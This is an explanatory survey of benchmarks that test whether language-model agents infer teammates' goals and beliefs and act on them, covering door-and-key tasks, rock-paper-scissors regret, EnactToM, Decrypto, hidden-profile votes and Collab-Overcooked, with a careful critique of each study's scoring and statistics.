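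In one scenario, the person asks, "Can you unlock this red door?" The gem is behind both a red door and a blue one, so if the agent opens only the red door, the person still can't reach the gem. In another, the person stands by a red door and asks for a red key, but will need two because two red doors block the way. The agent has to interpret the request using the map and the person's movements.

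Saad and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios. Eight contained requests they considered clear, six contained requests that left out necessary information, and six contained ambiguous requests. They tested each model with two prompts. The shorter one included two worked scenarios. The longer one had seven examples with written reasoning, plus extra instructions to infer the desired gem from the person's movements and words. Fifty-two students each did ten scenarios after seeing the two worked scenarios from the shorter prompt.

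| | Right goal, two scenarios | Right goal, seven examples | Fully correct plan, two scenarios | Fully correct plan, seven examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| Students | 80% | not tested | 71% | not tested |

Saad and colleagues conclude that, with the longer prompt, the two stronger models performed comparably to people. Their scores were comparable, but the students had no such coaching. Under matched conditions, GPT-4o inferred the right goal 50% of the time and the students 80%. GPT-4o's large gain from the longer prompt suggests that it could often make the inference once the prompt made clear that the task called for one. There were 20 scenarios, so the difference between GPT-4o's 85% and DeepSeek-R1's 80% is a single scenario.

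The students made mistakes too. The grid held two red keys, one of them behind a locked blue door. When the person walked towards a blue key and asked for "the red key", only 56% of the students inferred the right goal. Some went for the red key behind the door, although the person was fetching the blue key to open that door and needed the other red key.

Agents can also read too much into a request. Each model had to say whether each request was clear. Judging by the precision and recall that Saad and colleagues report, GPT-4o labelled all 20 requests unclear with the shorter prompt, including the eight clear ones. With the longer prompt, it still mislabelled five of the eight. A test made up only of indirect requests would miss this tendency, which could lead an agent to do things that nobody wanted.

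An agent can also infer a goal correctly and still fail to help suitably. The longer prompt raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy at inferring goals from 60% to 80%, but its score for choosing the best actions stayed at 73.5%. In the scenario with two red doors, it fetched one key and wrongly claimed that walls blocked the way to the other.

### Recognising a goal early and judging how sure to be

Accuracy at the end of a task is a poor guide to how useful an inference is, because by then there may be little left to help with. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) therefore varied how much of a plan the models saw. The plans came from four standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages by truck. For each plan, a model received a list of possible goals, about 14 on average, and gave each goal a probability. It then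 returned the most probable goal, or all the goals tied for first.

For comparison, the researchers used a conventional program that works out in advance which actions, called landmarks, an agent must take to reach each goal. The program returns the goal or goals with the largest share of landmarks already observed. The table shows how often the true goal was among those returned, with the average number of goals returned in brackets.

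| | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | All seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 45% (1.3) | 69% (1.1) | 99% (1.2) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% (4.9) | 77% (2.7) | 97% (1.3) |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% (4.6) | 45% (1.7) | 79% (1.3) |
| GPT-4o | 44% (4.1) | 36% (2.0) | 45% (1.8) |

An observer that returned every goal would always score 100%, so Gusmão and colleagues divide the credit for a right answer by the number of goals returned. Before this correction, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, scores higher than the landmark program when evidence is scarce, but it returned almost five goals at a time. After the correction, the landmark program leads 39% to 28% with 10% of the actions visible, and GPT-OSS-20B leads slightly, 94% to 89%, once all the actions are visible.

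GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed between the sparsest and the fullest evidence. Gusmão and colleagues infer that it relied on general knowledge of which goals are plausible and made little use of the actions. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time of the experiments, learned from the actions but tended to commit to a goal too soon. In one case it correctly narrowed the list to four goals, including the true one, and then chose a wrong one.

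GPT-OSS-20B may have outperformed GPT-5.4 because it reasoned for longer, writing between about 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (pieces of words) per problem compared with about 1,200. The researchers also didn't tell the models that actions might be missing, and some models took the gaps to mean that the sequence was impossible. Actions were removed at random from the whole plan, so a model that saw 10% of them might have seen the last one, whereas a teammate watching events unfold sees only the beginning. The experiment therefore tests reasoning from sparse evidence better than it tests early recognition of a goal. To measure early recognition, an evaluator could show the first few actions and record when the model settles on the right goal and keeps to it.

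An agent's probabilities should also be well calibrated, meaning that the goals it rates 80% likely turn out to be right about 80% of the time. Gusmão and colleagues collected probabilities but scored only the top choices. Their evidence of overconfidence comes from reading the models' explanations, so it doesn't show how large the problem is. One common way to score probabilities is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the goal was right and 0 if it was wrong. A wrong goal rated 98% likely then gets a penalty of 0.96, while one rated 60% likely gets 0.36. The difference matters in a team because an agent with low confidence in its inference can ask, wait, or do something useful under either goal. How accurate an inference must be before it is worth acting on depends on the task.

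Some newer tests also examine how an agent uses what it infers to help. The MindPower benchmark, as *MindHelper* (2026) describes it, has 590 examples in which a model watches a video of a person who either holds a false belief or has an unstated goal. The benchmark supplies correct answers for the person's mental state and for the decision and actions that should follow, so an evaluator can see where a model goes wrong. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person build something together, each with a private view of the goal. The experiment compares a robot controlled by GPT-5.4 nano with the same robot without its theory-of-mind module, which helps isolate what the module adds.

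Suitable help doesn't prove that an agent has inferred its teammate's goal. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) points out that evaluations rarely separate reacting to a partner's visible state from anticipating what the partner will do. A better test would hide the pot from the pantry cook, who would have to choose between an onion and a dish based only on the stove cook's movements.

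## Do agents act on what they know about a teammate?

To find out whether an agent uses what it knows about a teammate, researchers test both what it can report about the teammate and how well it acts with that teammate. Explaining why the two scores differ is harder.

### Prediction error and regret

The distinction between literal and functional theory of mind comes from *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025), which argues that most benchmarks measure only the literal kind because psychologists designed the original tests for people. Someone who expects a friend to be late will usually plan around it, so testers have little reason to check the planning separately. The paper argues that testers can't assume this consistency in a language model.

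They measure literal theory of mind by prediction error:

literal loss = D(φ(partner's actual actions), φ(predicted actions))

D measures distance. φ translates actions into whatever the tester wants to compare, such as intentions or beliefs. In the paper's experiments, φ leaves the actions unchanged and D is the percentage of wrong predictions.

They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the reward an agent lost compared with the best possible response to its partner:

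functional regret = Σₜ (rₜ* − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the agent's reward in round t, and rₜ* is what the best response would have earned. They also calculate what the regret would have been if the agent had always chosen the best response to its own predictions. If that regret is low but the actual regret is high, the agent could predict its partner but did not use the predictions.

The first test was rock-paper-scissors against a partner that made the same move in all 100 rounds. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best response earns 1 point a round, while random choice averages 0, so its regret (the shortfall from the best response) is 1. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted the partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.971 points a round, hardly better than random choice. If it had played the move that beats each move it predicted, its regret would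 have been 0.048.

That last number can be checked from the model's error rate, which was 3.2% of rounds. Against a partner that always plays rock, an agent that expects paper will play scissors and lose, scoring 2 points less than a win. An agent that expects scissors will play rock and tie, scoring 1 point less. If the two errors are equally common, they lower the average score by 0.032 × 1.5 = 0.048 points per round.

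| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had followed them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |

Game theory recommends mixing the three moves evenly against an unknown opponent, as the weaker models roughly did, because nobody can exploit that strategy. Riemer and colleagues reply that this protects an agent against the worst possible opponent but makes it do badly against the one it actually has. Their reply is especially strong for teammates, who aren't trying to exploit anyone. Riemer and colleagues also accept that literal theory of mind may be enough when a model only gives advice and a person makes the decision.

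The literal scores for Llama-2 and Mixtral come from a format that suits language models, in which the model continues a written record of the game. After dozens of identical moves, it can predict the next one by repeating the pattern. When Riemer and colleagues asked Mixtral for the partner's next move as a question, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%, and when it had to reason first, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about what guessing would give. In the question format, its regret was 0.881, compared with 0.606 if it had acted on its answers. This gap is much smaller than the one in the written-record format, and it isn't clear that the model "knew" its partner's habits in a sense that could have guided its choices.

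Regret is also informative only if different partners call for different responses. Riemer and colleagues propose checking this in advance by calculating how much an agent would lose if it played the best response to one partner while facing another. Suppose there are three possible partners in rock-paper-scissors, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. An agent that plays the best response to a randomly chosen partner loses 0, 1 or 2 points with equal probability, an average of 1 point a round. In a kitchen where either cook can do everything alone, the average loss would be close to zero, so low regret would be weak evidence of theory of mind.

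### Is the prediction wrong, or the response?

An agent may act badly because it predicts its partner badly, or because it responds badly to a correct prediction. Researchers can tell these causes apart by giving the agent the correct prediction.

Riemer and colleagues put the partner's actual next move in the prompt of Llama-3 70B, a model from 2024, as it played rock-paper-scissors. The model's regret, meaning the points it lost compared with the best possible play, was still 0.238 a round. Adding an instruction to maximise its reward cut this to 0.153, but the simple program, which had to learn its partner's habits from scratch, had a regret of only 0.083. Poor prediction cannot explain the model's regret, since it was given the partner's move. Riemer and colleagues suspect that the model had trouble reasoning over a long prompt, and removing the table of payoffs reduced its regret further,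 to 0.103.

The distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained on the reasoning of a larger one, had the opposite problem. Its actions were better than the program's, but its predictions were so poor that following them would have lost it 0.544 points a round. It might have repeated whichever move had been winning, which requires no prediction. Its results with partners that responded to its moves fit this explanation fairly well. Its regret rose to 0.906 in rock-paper-scissors and to 4.789 in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The simple program's regret was below 0.25 in both games. However, the model beat the program in a third game, where the players prefer different outcomes but both want to agree on one.

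Results with a more recent model suggest that the main difficulty can be inference. In *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), GPT-5.4 played a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two options, in which the seeker wins if both players choose the same option and the hider wins if they choose differently. Its opponents were programs of order 0, 1 or 2, so the researchers knew what each opponent expected the model to do next. When GPT-5.4 relied on its own estimate of that expectation, it chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions (66.7%). When given the true expectation, it did so in 52 of 54 (96.3%).

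The model still had to infer a choice from the supplied belief. If a hider expects the seeker to choose the first option, the model has to work out that the hider will choose the second. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule would be enough for this small step. But the content of the belief did matter, since GPT-5.4 did much worse when they gave it beliefs shuffled from other decisions. In a separate test without help, its estimates of what the opponent believed were less accurate than a constant guess.

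These results are consistent with the earlier ones. A partner that always plays rock is trivial to predict, so an agent that does badly against it probably predicted the move but chose the wrong response. An opponent that keeps updating its expectations is much harder to predict. The GPT-5.4 result comes from only six matches in one competitive game and is worth repeating with teammates.

Good play can also hide poor predictions. With only two options, an agent that thinks its opponent is 51% likely to choose the first will act the same way as one that puts the chance at 99%. Xie and colleagues therefore treat better play as evidence of adaptation, not of theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues are less strict. They define functional theory of mind by the problem it solves, so an agent can have it without an explicit model of anyone's mind. On their definition, the simple learning program has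 some functional theory of mind, at least with partners this simple. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent will cope with a new kind of partner has reason to prefer the stricter definition, though neither is wrong.

One possible remedy is to make the agent write down its view of the partner before it acts, but results are mixed. Xie and colleagues asked models to state the opponent's strategy, its likely next move and the best reply. With this step, GPT-5.4 scored about 9 more points per 50-round match as a hider against an order-2 opponent, but there was no clear difference when it was the seeker. Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, scored 27 to 32 points lower against an opponent that repeated winning moves and switched after losing ones. Writing down a belief can only help if the belief is reasonably accurate and the model can act on it.

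*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) shows a case in which a belief seems to influence a choice. The study followed a small reasoning model through a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, it estimated which type of opponent the model thought it faced and how likely the model was to defect. In one round against an opponent that always cooperated, the probability of defection rose sharply once the model had settled on the right type. Defecting against such an opponent earns the most points, so the model would have low regret and therefore good functional theory of mind, but it would be a terrible teammate. Regret measures how well an agent adapts to its partner in pursuit of its own reward, not how willing it is to cooperate, unless the two share a reward.

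According to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), people with certain clinical profiles can correctly identify what others believe but fail to use this when predicting what those others will do. *SimpleToM* (2024) tests models for the same gap with three kinds of question about a short story: whether a character is aware of something, what the character will do next, and whether a given action was reasonable. In the kitchen, these might be whether the stove cook knows that the onions have run out, whether it will come to the counter for one, and whether coming was sensible. The second and third questions require the model to apply its understanding to predict or judge someone else's behaviour, but not to choose an action of its own.

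### EnactToM: a household with secrets

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' actions and answers together in 300 cooperative household tasks, set in simulated 3D homes and mostly for teams of three. Each agent has secrets, such as which cabinet an object belongs on or which rooms it may not enter. It can send only a few messages, and in 57% of the tasks it can message only certain teammates.

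A coding agent writes each task, starting with a formal goal. Part of the goal is physical, for example that a bowl is on a table, and the rest is about what the agents know. If φ stands for "the bowl is on the table", then K_B(φ) means that agent B knows this, and K_A(K_B(φ)) means that agent A knows that B knows it. The tasks nest up to three K operators. The coding agent then divides the necessary facts among the agents as secrets, which may state facts and restrictions but not whom to tell or when.

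Each task must pass several checks. A planning program looks for a sequence of actions and messages that reaches the goal. Two language models grade the design on criteria such as whether every agent is needed. Finally, a team attempts the task with all secrets revealed to everyone, and Juneja and colleagues reject the task if the team fails. Without this last check, 51% of the generated tasks would have been unsolvable even with full information.

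In one of the tasks, a picture frame has to go on a particular kitchen cabinet. The first agent knows which cabinet but can't enter the kitchen. The second knows where the frame is but can't enter the room it's in. The third can go to both places but knows neither fact. The first agent worked on other jobs for 15 turns without telling anyone about the cabinet. Meanwhile the second agent guessed which cabinet it was, and the third put the frame on the wrong one as instructed. The first agent sent the correction too late.

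A team succeeds if it achieves all the physical goals. The knowledge goals become questions at the end of the episode, such as what state one agent thinks the fridge is in. Each model attempts each task three times, and the headline score counts a task only if all three attempts succeed. The tasks are divided into a standard set and a hard set. On the hard set, all seven models scored 0%, but they answered an average of 45.0% of the questions correctly. Juneja and colleagues conclude that frontier models can often state what their partners know but can't reliably use it.

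### Does the 0% show a gap between knowing and acting?

The headline compares success in all three attempts with average accuracy over single attempts, while the table gives single-attempt averages for both. Some runs of the last three models were incomplete, and Juneja and colleagues counted the missing attempts as failures.

| | Standard: acting | Standard: answering | Hard: acting | Hard: answering |
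|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

On the hard tasks, the models succeeded in about 5% of single attempts and answered correctly in 45%. When each measure requires all three attempts to be right, the averages are 0% and 16%. The gap on these tasks is therefore large even when both measures are scored the same way. But the 0% adds almost no information to the 5%, because a model with a 5% chance on every task would succeed three times in a row on only about one task in 8,000.

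The scores also seem to come from fewer tasks than the benchmark contains. Juneja and colleagues describe 150 tasks in each set, but the overall scores for three attempts are all multiples of 2.5%, which fits 40 tasks. The separate scores for cooperative tasks and tasks with private objectives fit 22 and 18 tasks. With 40 tasks, a model with a 7% chance of succeeding on all three attempts at a task would still score zero about one time in twenty.

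Low scores on the hard tasks are partly a result of how the tasks were made. The coding agent wrote new tasks after seeing examples from the existing pool. Current models had failed 90% of the examples used for the hard set, compared with 80% for the standard set. The pipeline also normally accepted a task only if a model failed it with private facts and succeeded once everyone had all the facts. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the scores don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary teamwork. Some tasks may also have passed this filter by chance. If a model has a 50% chance of success in both conditions, and the pipeline runs each once, the task passes a quarter of the time even though secrecy makes no difference.

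The results on the standard tasks are the biggest problem for the claim that models know more than they can use, because both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. All seven models scored higher at answering on the hard set than on the standard set (Gemini-Pro rose from 27.5% to 63.3%), while most scored much lower at acting. The hard tasks evidently had easier questions. The size of the gap between answering and acting therefore depends on which questions accompany which tasks, and the benchmark does not match the two for difficulty.

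The questions may also be about facts other than the ones that decide success. For example, an agent might know that its teammate saw the fridge open but not know which cabinet the teammate needs to find. And because the questions come at the end, an agent may answer using information it got after making its mistake. A stricter test would be to ask the agent about the decisive fact just before it acts, then compare its answer with its action. The question should be asked in a separate copy of the episode so that it doesn't serve as a hint.

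Juneja and colleagues also read the records of 40 failures and attributed 37 of them to problems with tracking and sharing knowledge. Many of their examples are convincing, including the picture frame, but others are less so. In one, an agent opened a fridge and never told its teammates. Juneja and colleagues class this as a break in the chain of who knows what, a category that covers 8 of the 40 failures. But only physical goals count towards success, and the fridge was open. The agent's last message mentioned a bottle it still had to find, which may be why the team failed. In some tasks with private objectives, they also count an agent as failing when it tells its teammates that its objective conflicts with theirs. Such openness may be poor strategy, but a user might well prefer it.

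The check with shared secrets shows that the tasks were possible and that a team with full information could find and move objects well enough to complete them. But sharing the secrets also removes the need to send messages and makes things easier to find. The check therefore can't show whether a team without shared secrets failed because an agent didn't realise its partner lacked a fact, because it realised this but put off the message, or because the team wasted too many turns searching.

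Another comparison by Juneja and colleagues is more direct evidence about coordination. When they relaxed the rule that secrets could not explain how to coordinate, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. Agents could apparently pass on the right facts when told to, so part of the difficulty was deciding what to pass on and to whom. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark built from failures of multi-agent systems, cites the 0% result as evidence of a gap between reporting beliefs and using them, but also cautions that some coordination failures come from communication protocols, tool use or system design.

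### Decrypto: hints for one listener and not another

A household test always involves some searching and carrying. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) avoids this by using a word game in which the only hard part is reasoning about the other players.

Alice and Bob share four secret keywords in a fixed order, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice receives a code of three different digits, say 2-3-4, and publicly gives a hint for the keyword at each of those positions, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob guesses the code, and so does Eve, an eavesdropper who doesn't know the keywords but remembers all the earlier hints and codes. Everyone then sees the correct code. Eve wins if she guesses two codes or Bob gets two wrong, and Alice and Bob win if they last eight turns. Alice needs hints that are clear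 to Bob, who knows the keywords, but obscure to Eve, who knows only the earlier hints and codes. Bob does best if he considers how Alice expects Eve to interpret a hint.

The researchers used Decrypto to test three abilities. Two of the tests resemble an experiment in which a child opens a sweet box, finds pencils in it, and has to say what they thought was inside before opening it, or what another child would think. Eve first guesses the keywords. In separate prompts, the researchers then reveal the keywords and ask what she thought they were beforehand (representational change), or what a second eavesdropper would think they were (false belief). The third ability is perspective taking. After giving her hints, Alice has to predict which code Eve will guess.

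Lupu and colleagues report that reasoning models were "significantly worse" at these tests than older models. Llama 3.1-70B, from 2024, slightly outperformed Claude 3.7 with extended thinking and OpenAI's o1 on the easier versions of the first two tests, which a model passes by giving any answer other than the real keywords. On the stricter versions, where a model had to repeat its own earlier guess, none scored above 10%. But each prompt was independent, so the model had to make the same guess again without remembering it. The stricter versions therefore measure consistency between prompts as much as they measure whether a model understands that beliefs can change.

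In the perspective-taking test, every model except Llama predicted that Eve would guess the right code on nearly every turn, but she did so on only about 52% of turns. Lupu and colleagues argue that the models failed to account for Eve not having the keywords, and that if they did expect her to guess the code, they should have chosen different hints.

The numbers alone don't establish this. Alice had to predict a single code, and if Eve guesses correctly about half the time, the correct code is usually Eve's most likely guess. A rational Alice could therefore predict the correct code on nearly every turn and be right about half the time. This also explains why Llama, whose predictions looked the most realistic about how often Eve would succeed, was less accurate than the others at predicting her guesses. Asking Alice for the probability that Eve will guess the code would remove the problem.

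The models' written explanations are better evidence. Lupu and colleagues found models expecting Eve to succeed even on the first turn, when she has no earlier hints and a 1 in 24 chance of guessing the code. Only Llama pointed out that she could do no better than guess at random. Reminding the models in capital letters that Eve did not know the keywords did not help. So these models sometimes treated their own information as if everyone had it. But the experiment doesn't show how often, and it tested no models released after the first half of 2025.

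Lupu and colleagues also used the game itself to check whether literal skill carries over. They recorded ten games between pairs of people and a model playing Eve, then replayed them with other models in Bob's place. The people had won 40% of the games, while Claude 3.7 won 17% and GPT-4o won 3%. The researchers also tested ExploreToM-8B, a version of Llama 3.1-8B that another group had trained on theory-of-mind questions. Like the original Llama, it won no games as Bob, and it guessed fewer codes than the original as Eve. The training brought no visible benefit, though with only ten games the differences between the two models could easily be due to chance.

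### Hidden profiles: facts that only one member knows

Some groups fail even when they can exchange unlimited messages with no eavesdropper, because nobody mentions the decisive facts. Psychologists have studied this since 1985 with tasks called hidden profiles. Suppose four people have to choose between two job applicants. All four know the same three points in favour of the first applicant, and each also knows a different point in favour of the second. Each person prefers the first applicant, knowing three points in favour of the first and only one in favour of the second. If they pool what they know, the second wins by four points to three.

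According to *Consilience* (2026), a meta-analysis of studies with people found that when facts are split among members, groups spend much more time on facts everyone already has than on facts only one member has, and choose correctly less often than groups in which everyone has all the facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) turned this design into a benchmark for language models, HiddenBench. Each task should be easy enough that agents with all the facts choose correctly at least 80% of the time before any discussion, and the facts should be hidden well enough that agents with only their own share do so at most 20% of the time.

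In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic published results for its own Claude models in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*. In 400 trials per model, groups of four copies of a model discussed a choice between two options, such as which property to buy, and then voted. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

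The better option needed at least three of the four votes to win. If the agents voted independently at random between the two options, it would win 5/16 of the time, or 31%, so a score of 36% is slightly above chance. The weaker groups did no better, or not much better, than random voters, even though each agent could have solved the problem alone if given all the facts.

Single agents scored almost perfectly, so the groups did not fail because the choices were too difficult or because the models weighed the evidence differently from the people who wrote the answers. The failure must arise somewhere between the agents receiving separate facts and voting together. An agent may not realise that its fact is private, which would be a failure of literal theory of mind. It may realise this and say nothing, or mention the fact once and give in when the others disagree. Or the others may give the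 fact too little weight. The votes alone don't show which of these happened.

Evaluators could narrow this down by checking whether each private fact came up in discussion and recording who changed their vote after hearing it. They could also ask each agent beforehand which facts its teammates had, to see whether it understood the situation. A group in which everyone had all the facts would be another useful control, as with Sun and colleagues' paired puzzles.

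Anthropic concludes that all its models understand in the abstract that a consensus can be wrong, but lack the disposition to act on this without prompting. That may be true, but if disposition were the whole problem, simple instructions should recover most of the loss. In the paired puzzles, they recovered well under half. Anthropic also found that more generally intelligent models scored higher on hidden profiles, which suggests that capability matters too.

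Sharing information helps a team only if teammates believe it, but agents can also believe teammates too easily. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose between routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent wasn't warned about this, but the reports overlapped, so it could eventually notice that one scout kept contradicting the others. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the smaller Sonnet models fell to 62%. The agent did best here by discounting the scout that disagreed, whereas a group with a hidden profile does best by listening to the member that disagrees. A general instruction to trust teammates more, or less, would therefore help in one experiment and hurt in the other. To do well in both, an agent has to work out why a particular teammate disagrees and act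 on that.

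## How can single requests, replies and joint steps be scored?

Some benchmarks score each request, reply or action while the team works, in an attempt to locate where things went wrong. A group's vote on a hidden profile doesn't show this. The scores depend heavily on the rule for deciding whether a step helped.

### One recipe, two sets of equipment

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the kitchen of the cooking game so that neither cook can finish a dish alone. One cook, Bob, has the pot, the oven and the serving hatch. The other, Alice, has the ingredients, the empty dishes, a chopping board and a blender. They share only a counter, and only Bob has the recipe. The hard part is knowing what to ask for and when, since both cooks can see the state of the whole kitchen and neither has to work out what the other can see.

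A language model controls each cook. To get a bell pepper, Bob asks Alice to pick one up at the dispenser and place it on the counter. The cooks can also talk freely, but each request has to name the exact action in a fixed format so that a program can check it.

The 30 recipes span six levels of difficulty. A boiled egg (level 1) takes at least 7 actions, and a patty made from three vegetables (level 6) takes at least 34, about half of them Alice's. Teams get 1.5 times as long as the fastest solution takes.

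### From whole trajectories to single requests

For every recipe, Sun and colleagues wrote out one or more reference trajectories, which are sequences of actions known to complete the task. Each cook has its own sequence. The Trajectory Efficiency Score (TES) compares what a cook did with its reference:

TES = (1 + b²)D / (m + b²n)

Here m is the number of actions in the reference, n is the number of actions the cook has taken, and D is the number of reference actions it has matched in order. The constant b sets the penalty for wasted actions, and the researchers used 0.95. If a recipe has several references, the score uses the best match.

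For simplicity, let b = 1. Suppose the reference has 8 actions and the cook has taken 10, matching 6 of the 8. TES is 2 × 6 / (8 + 10) = 0.667. The cook has covered 75% of the reference, and 60% of its actions matched it. TES is the harmonic mean of these two shares, a kind of average that is weighted toward the lower one. A cook therefore can't score well by doing very little or by trying everything.

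TES matches actions from the first reference action and stops at the first one that is missing. In an example from the paper, the reference is to pick up tofu, put it on the board, cut it, pick up the pieces and put them on the counter. A cook does the first three, then picks up an egg and puts that on the counter. ROUGE-L, a common measure for comparing texts, would give 0.8 because it also counts the final action, which appears in both lists. TES gives 0.6, which is fairer because putting an egg on the counter doesn't help make chopped tofu.

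To score a single step, the researchers take the difference it makes:

incremental score = TES after the step − TES before it

In the example with 8 reference actions, a useful eleventh action raises TES to 2 × 7 / (8 + 11) = 0.737, an incremental score of 0.070. A useless one lowers TES to 2 × 6 / (8 + 11) = 0.632, an incremental score of −0.035.

Two other scores use only the sign of this difference. The initiating score is the share of required collaborations in which one cook requested something that would have raised the other's TES. The responding score is the share in which the other cook's response did raise it. For a single action, the difference is positive exactly when the action matches the next step of a reference. A late request therefore scores the same as a timely one, as long as the partner still needs to take that step.

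The two scores can differ in either direction. In one run, Bob asked Alice to cut a pumpkin but forgot to ask her to put it on the board first. She added the missing step, so the request failed and the response succeeded. In another run, Bob correctly requested a cauliflower, but Alice's command used "dispenser" instead of the required "ingredient_dispenser". Her response counted as a failure even though she understood the request and tried to carry it out. A low responding score can therefore reflect trouble with the game's command format.

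### Where the cooks went wrong

Sun and colleagues tested 11 models, most of them from 2024, and ran each recipe ten times. The table shows success rates for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the best closed and open models tested. It also includes results for five pairs of human volunteers, who had 20 seconds for each step and could talk to each other.

| Level | Minimum actions | GPT-4o success | DeepSeek-R1 success | People: success | People: initiating | People: responding |
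|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 86% | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 97.0% |
| 3 | 16 | 68% | 98% | 100% | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| 4 | 17 | 34% | 82% | 100% | 93.5% | 94.5% |
| 5 | 27 | 2% | 44% | 90% | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| 6 | 34 | 4% | 30% | 100% | 87.5% | 90.5% |

GPT-4o's collapse is now an old result, but it shows what the finer scores can add. Some decline was inevitable, because longer recipes give a team more chances to fail. But if GPT-4o had been equally reliable at every action, its 94% success with 7 actions would imply about 74% with 34. Its actual success rate was 4%, so something was making the individual steps harder.

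Most models with at least 14 billion parameters were better at responding than at initiating, and both scores fell as the recipes got harder. Sun and colleagues conclude that starting a collaboration is the main bottleneck. Yadav and colleagues found the opposite with o3, which asked for information competently but often didn't provide it. The tasks may explain the difference. Alice has no recipe and little to do until she is asked to take a specific action, whereas o3 had its own tasks to finish and had to decide to help. The kitchen results therefore measure whether a model can follow a request more than whether it will help when it has other work to do.

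To find out where requests went wrong, the researchers tested four models separately on each of five consecutive actions that Bob needed from Alice in level 3 recipes. The models did well on the first action and worse on later ones. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-70B increasingly requested actions too early or requested ones already done. Rewriting the recipe so that each line described a single action improved the scores, but they still declined along the sequence. When the researchers moved a later action to the first line, the models handled it about as well as the original first action.

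Sun and colleagues suggest that models favour the beginning of a sequence because of their training, and also have trouble keeping track of long sequences. The second explanation seems to account for most of the evidence. A model can request the first step of a recipe without working out how much the team has completed, and an agent that had lost track of the team's progress would probably ask too early or twice. The experiment doesn't rule out the first explanation, though, because moving an action to the top both puts it at the beginning and removes the need to track progress.

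Partial credit also distinguishes between teams that all fail. Five of the models never completed a level 3 recipe, but the average TES of their two cooks ranged from 9% for the smallest Qwen model to 36% for GPT-3.5. A developer trying to improve these models would learn more from those scores than from their success rates, which were all zero.

None of these scores shows how well the same model would have cooked alone with all the equipment. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues gave each agent in a pair half of a puzzle. They object that games like Overcooked are difficult even with full information, so their scores mix the difficulty of coordinating with the difficulty of the task. The rewritten recipe supports this objection, since making the instructions easier to read raised a score meant to measure collaboration.

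Later experiments have changed the kitchen as well as the agents. *Theory of Scene* (2026) used the same six levels, but let both agents reach every station, gave both the full recipe and removed the request action. Almost every run delivered the dish, so the researchers had to compare methods by the number of dishes delivered in 50 steps. This result fits the idea that separate equipment and a private recipe cause much of the difficulty, but the comparison isn't controlled and doesn't show how the newer agents would do in the original kitchen.

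### When either cook could finish alone

In the original kitchen, Bob has to ask for help, even if asking is inefficient. *Beyond Task Success*, a workshop paper from ICML 2026 (a major machine-learning conference), adds layouts in which either agent could complete the task alone. Bob can then choose whether to ask, and asking may be the worse choice. If he could fetch an onion himself in four steps, asking Alice and then waiting six steps for it would slow the team down even if she did exactly what he asked.

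The researchers therefore examined the record of each run to see what happened to requests, which actions were redundant, and how much the agents relied on each other's work. They also counted corrections by the verifier, a program that checks the agents' moves. They tested models from three families and varied which model played which role.

Teams with high success often coordinated inefficiently. They delivered the dish but repeated work, answered requests late or not at all, and needed corrections from the verifier. Results also depended strongly on which model had which role. Scaffolds that prompted the agents to reason about each other's minds improved some measures but didn't reliably fix these problems.

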